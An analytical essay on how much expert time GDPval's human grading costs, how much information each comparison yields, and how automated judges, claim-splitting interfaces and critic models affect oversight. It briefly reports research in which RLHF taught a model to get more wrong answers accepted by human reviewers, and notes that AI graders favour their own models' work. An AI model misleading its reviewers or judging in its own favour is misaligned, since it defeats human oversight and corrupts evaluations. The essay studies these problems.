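The 109 minutes is an average over each expert's first grading of a task, so it includes time spent reading the request and the files. Later comparisons on the same task probably take less time. The 404 minutes is less certain because nobody timed the work. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours (about 570 minutes) and a median of five hours for the same 220 tasks.

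For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes each, these comparisons would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The true figures are probably lower, since an expert who graded several attempts at one task had to read the files only once.

### How much an expert's comparison reveals

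Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. If both are right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a p of about 0.82. By the usual formula for a two-way choice, a comparison carries at most 0.33 bits, so each bit takes at least five and a half hours of expert time, which costs about $260. The people who compared Atari clips could provide a few hundred bits per hour, although a bit about a video game isn't worth the same as a bit about a legal memo.

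The 0.33 is a rough estimate. It ignores ties, which the researchers counted as half an agreement when the other grader picked a winner. It also treats every disagreement as a grader's mistake, though one expert may care more about layout and another about the calculations.

The researchers also asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. About 29% rated it bad or worse, including 3% that rated it catastrophic, meaning that using it would do serious harm. The remaining 48% or so rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. A loss in GDPval therefore usually means that an expert preferred the other deliverable, and much less often that the work was unusable.

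OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agreed with experts 66% of the time. If its errors are independent of theirs, it is right about 75% of the time, and each of its comparisons gives about 0.18 bits of information, a little over half as much as an expert's. It takes far less time and money than an expert, but running it again mostly repeats its mistakes, and some of them are systematic. It agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

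The automated grader compares deliverables using written criteria. In the later conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues report that trained experts wrote these criteria and a second expert from the occupation reviewed them, so even automated grading began with human work. The researchers still recommend comparisons by experts.

### When trying a model first saves time

A professional could let a model attempt each task, review the result, and redo the work only if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of attempts that succeed, the average time is

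time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

The model takes only a few minutes, so trying it first saves time only if w × 404 is greater than about 109, which means the success rate w must be above 27%. To save money, the success rate must be above 86/361, or 24%. If the average task really takes 9.5 hours, the time threshold falls to 19%.

The published results are consistent with the 27% figure. The first four rows of the table give the paper's win rates and speeds. The values in the last two rows and the remaining columns come from the same formula.

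| Model | Wins against the human expert | Average minutes spent redoing work | Speed compared with using no model | Share of human time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 354 | 0.87× | 24% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 286 | 1.02× | 28% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 262 | 1.08× | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 246 | 1.12× | 31% |
| Hypothetical | 85% | 61 | 2.4× | 64% |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 0 | 3.7× | 100% |

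GPT-4o was below the threshold and slowed people down, while o4-mini was just above it and barely saved them any time. Asking a weak model to try again wastes even more time. Someone who kept asking GPT-4o until it succeeded would take more than twice as long as someone who did the work alone.

As models improve, reviewing takes up most of the remaining human time. Even a model that never failed would make people only 3.7 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output.

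The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people redo failed work from the beginning. Most of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable, and repairing one would often take less than 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect reviews to get faster as people become more familiar with the task.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that reviewers never misjudge the work. Suppose a model succeeds 85% of the time and a reviewer is right 82% of the time. The reviewer rejects 27% of the deliverables, and more than half of those were good enough. Redoing the good ones reduces the speed-up from 2.4 to 1.8, and about 3% of the deliverables are faulty but pass the review. The formula also omits the cost of a catastrophic mistake that gets through.

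### Why stronger work takes more effort to judge

A weak model's work often has faults that an expert can see in a minute. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced had stray black squares in them, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. People then preferred its work five percentage points more often. But the faults that a model can find by looking at a page are also quick for a human reviewer to find, so the faults that remain take longer to find.

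Catastrophic failures are also rare. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, and experts called about 3% of its losing deliverables catastrophic, so at most about one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. An expert would have to review for about 100 hours, on average, to find one.

Finding a subtle fault can require redoing much of the task. For example, a band's stage plan may have neat icons and clear labels but still send the wrong voice to the drummer's speaker. To notice this, the reviewer has to work out from the request what each musician should hear, which is a large part of drawing the plan. Similarly, the surest way to check a financial forecast is to recalculate it. The average review takes 27% as long as the task, and this share will rise if reviewers have to redo more of the work.

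Training on human approval can make faults harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at answering questions about long passages or at writing programs, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

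We would expect this if reviewers penalise only the mistakes they notice, because training then removes those mistakes and leaves the others. The people in this study had much less time than GDPval's experts, who would probably have caught more mistakes. But developers want to avoid the expense of giving every reviewer two hours.

Comparisons also become less reliable as the two options become more alike. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences held up less often than strong ones (58.6% against 73.9%) and carried about a third as much information. Slight preferences made up 39% of the original preferences, and the average answer carried about 0.28 bits. If better models raised that share to 80%, the average would fall to 0.18 bits, and people would need to make over 50% more comparisons to provide as much information.

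The effect is larger when the aim is to tell which of two models is better. To be reasonably sure that a preference isn't due to chance, researchers need roughly 0.96/d² comparisons, where d is how far the observed preference lies from an even split. If error-free experts would prefer one model's work 60% of the time, experts who are right 82% of the time will prefer it only about 56.5% of the time. Detecting that preference takes about 230 comparisons, or about 420 hours at 109 minutes each. If error-free experts would prefer it 52% of the time, detecting the preference takes about 5,700 comparisons and over 10,000 hours. Reducing the gap between two models to a fifth means 25 times as many comparisons are needed, even if the experts are just as accurate.

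Comparisons against a fixed human standard also become less informative as models improve. When a model beats the human expert half of the time, the result is unpredictable and a comparison provides the full 0.33 bits. At 85%, the result is mostly predictable, and a comparison provides only about 0.17 bits but still takes 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human's work with that of stronger models over time. This would make the results uncertain again, but graders would have to judge closer pairs.

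There is little direct evidence of how judging changes from one generation of models to the next. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's, but some of this difference is due to chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that won half of its comparisons.

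GDPval's analysis uses a single average review time for every model, and nobody appears to have published how long the same experts take to judge successive generations of models on the same tasks. Reviews could even get quicker at first as models improve, because well-organised work is easier to read.

### Help for human judges

Dividing a long comparison into small ones can make it easier. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that breaks two answers into short claims, each with a single piece of information. It fades claims barely related to the question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers, so people can see where the answers differ.

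In a test with 160 crowd workers, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer, but it added 18 seconds to each judgment. If accuracy rose from 70% to 74.7%, each answer would carry about 55% more information. The extra time would then be worthwhile for judgments that normally take longer than about 33 seconds. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority's choices in an existing dataset, which were not necessarily correct.

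Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. It may also miss the faults that matter most in professional work. Every claim in a business plan can be reasonable even if the plan as a whole makes no sense, and a list of a report's claims won't show what the report left out.

Models can also help by pointing out faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

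A good criticism saves time because confirming a fault is usually much quicker than searching for it. If a critic points out that the drummer's speaker is missing a singer, the technician can check in seconds. But reviewers still have to search for the faults the critic missed, and they may stop looking once they have a list. They may also accept false criticisms, as professional translators did with some of the false error markings that researchers planted.

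Experts can also write down in advance what a good answer must contain, as physicians did for HealthBench. Checking one narrow criterion takes less effort than comparing two whole documents, and a model can often do it. The criteria can also come from people's comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read examples of people's choices and proposed reasons for them, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers reduced these reasons to 12 features and fitted a weight to each. The resulting model predicted the preferences of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. Language models that judged directly also chose answers containing personal memories much more often than users chose such answers.

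A test can stay difficult for strong models if an answer has to meet every criterion. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, has 1,275 expert-written criteria for 100 documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. The best model scored 33.2% in results from Artificial Analysis (2026). With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would score about the same, if its failures were independent. This rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of criteria would fail almost a quarter of perfect answers.

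Experts can't write criteria for faults they don't expect. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page describes a benchmark for legal work that separately checks each deliverable against its source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

Machine checks, where possible, avoid most of these problems. A program can run tests on a model's code, or inspect a company's database after a model has made a series of changes. The time this takes a person doesn't depend on how strong the model is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes a proof about Ramsey numbers that the model found and the proof checker Lean later verified. Nobody had to search the proof for subtle mistakes, although a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

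Somebody also has to write the tests and correct any errors in them. Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computing tasks, recently got updated tests for the same 66 tasks. Much of GDPval has no such test, because no program can determine whether a presentation will persuade a client. OpenAI's automated grader couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access or couldn't run the necessary software.

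### Who grades GDPval now

The best models scored much higher on GDPval in 2026 than when it came out in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025, with work at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Epoch AI, in GDPval's standard scoring, experts compare the work without knowing who did it.

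Developers have since turned to GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis gives models the same tasks along with a web browser and a computer to work on. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) included GDPval-AA scores but no win rate against human experts. The tables for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September included neither. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of language models now picks the winner of each comparison, a job that took experts more than an hour.

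The latest version covers models released up to November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 has an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so even with inexpensive judges, the test can't be used to tell which of the three is best.

It is also unclear whether the AI judges prefer the same work that experts do. On the previous version's scale, human experts' work was rated about 1000, GPT-5.5's 1494 and that of an early release of Gemini 3.1 Pro 962. These ratings imply that the judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work to an expert's about 94% of the time and Gemini's about 45%. OpenAI's figures, which count ties as successes, were 84.9% and 67.3%. The models used different tools in the two tests, which may explain some of the difference, but the AI judges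 may also have reacted more strongly than experts did to differences between the two models' work.

Only experts can decide which piece of work is better, and checking an AI judge also takes a lot of their time. To measure the judge's rate of agreement with experts to within five percentage points, researchers need about 345 expert comparisons, which take about 630 hours at 109 minutes each. They would have to repeat the check as models improve, because OpenAI's automated grader was least reliable on OpenAI's own strongest models.
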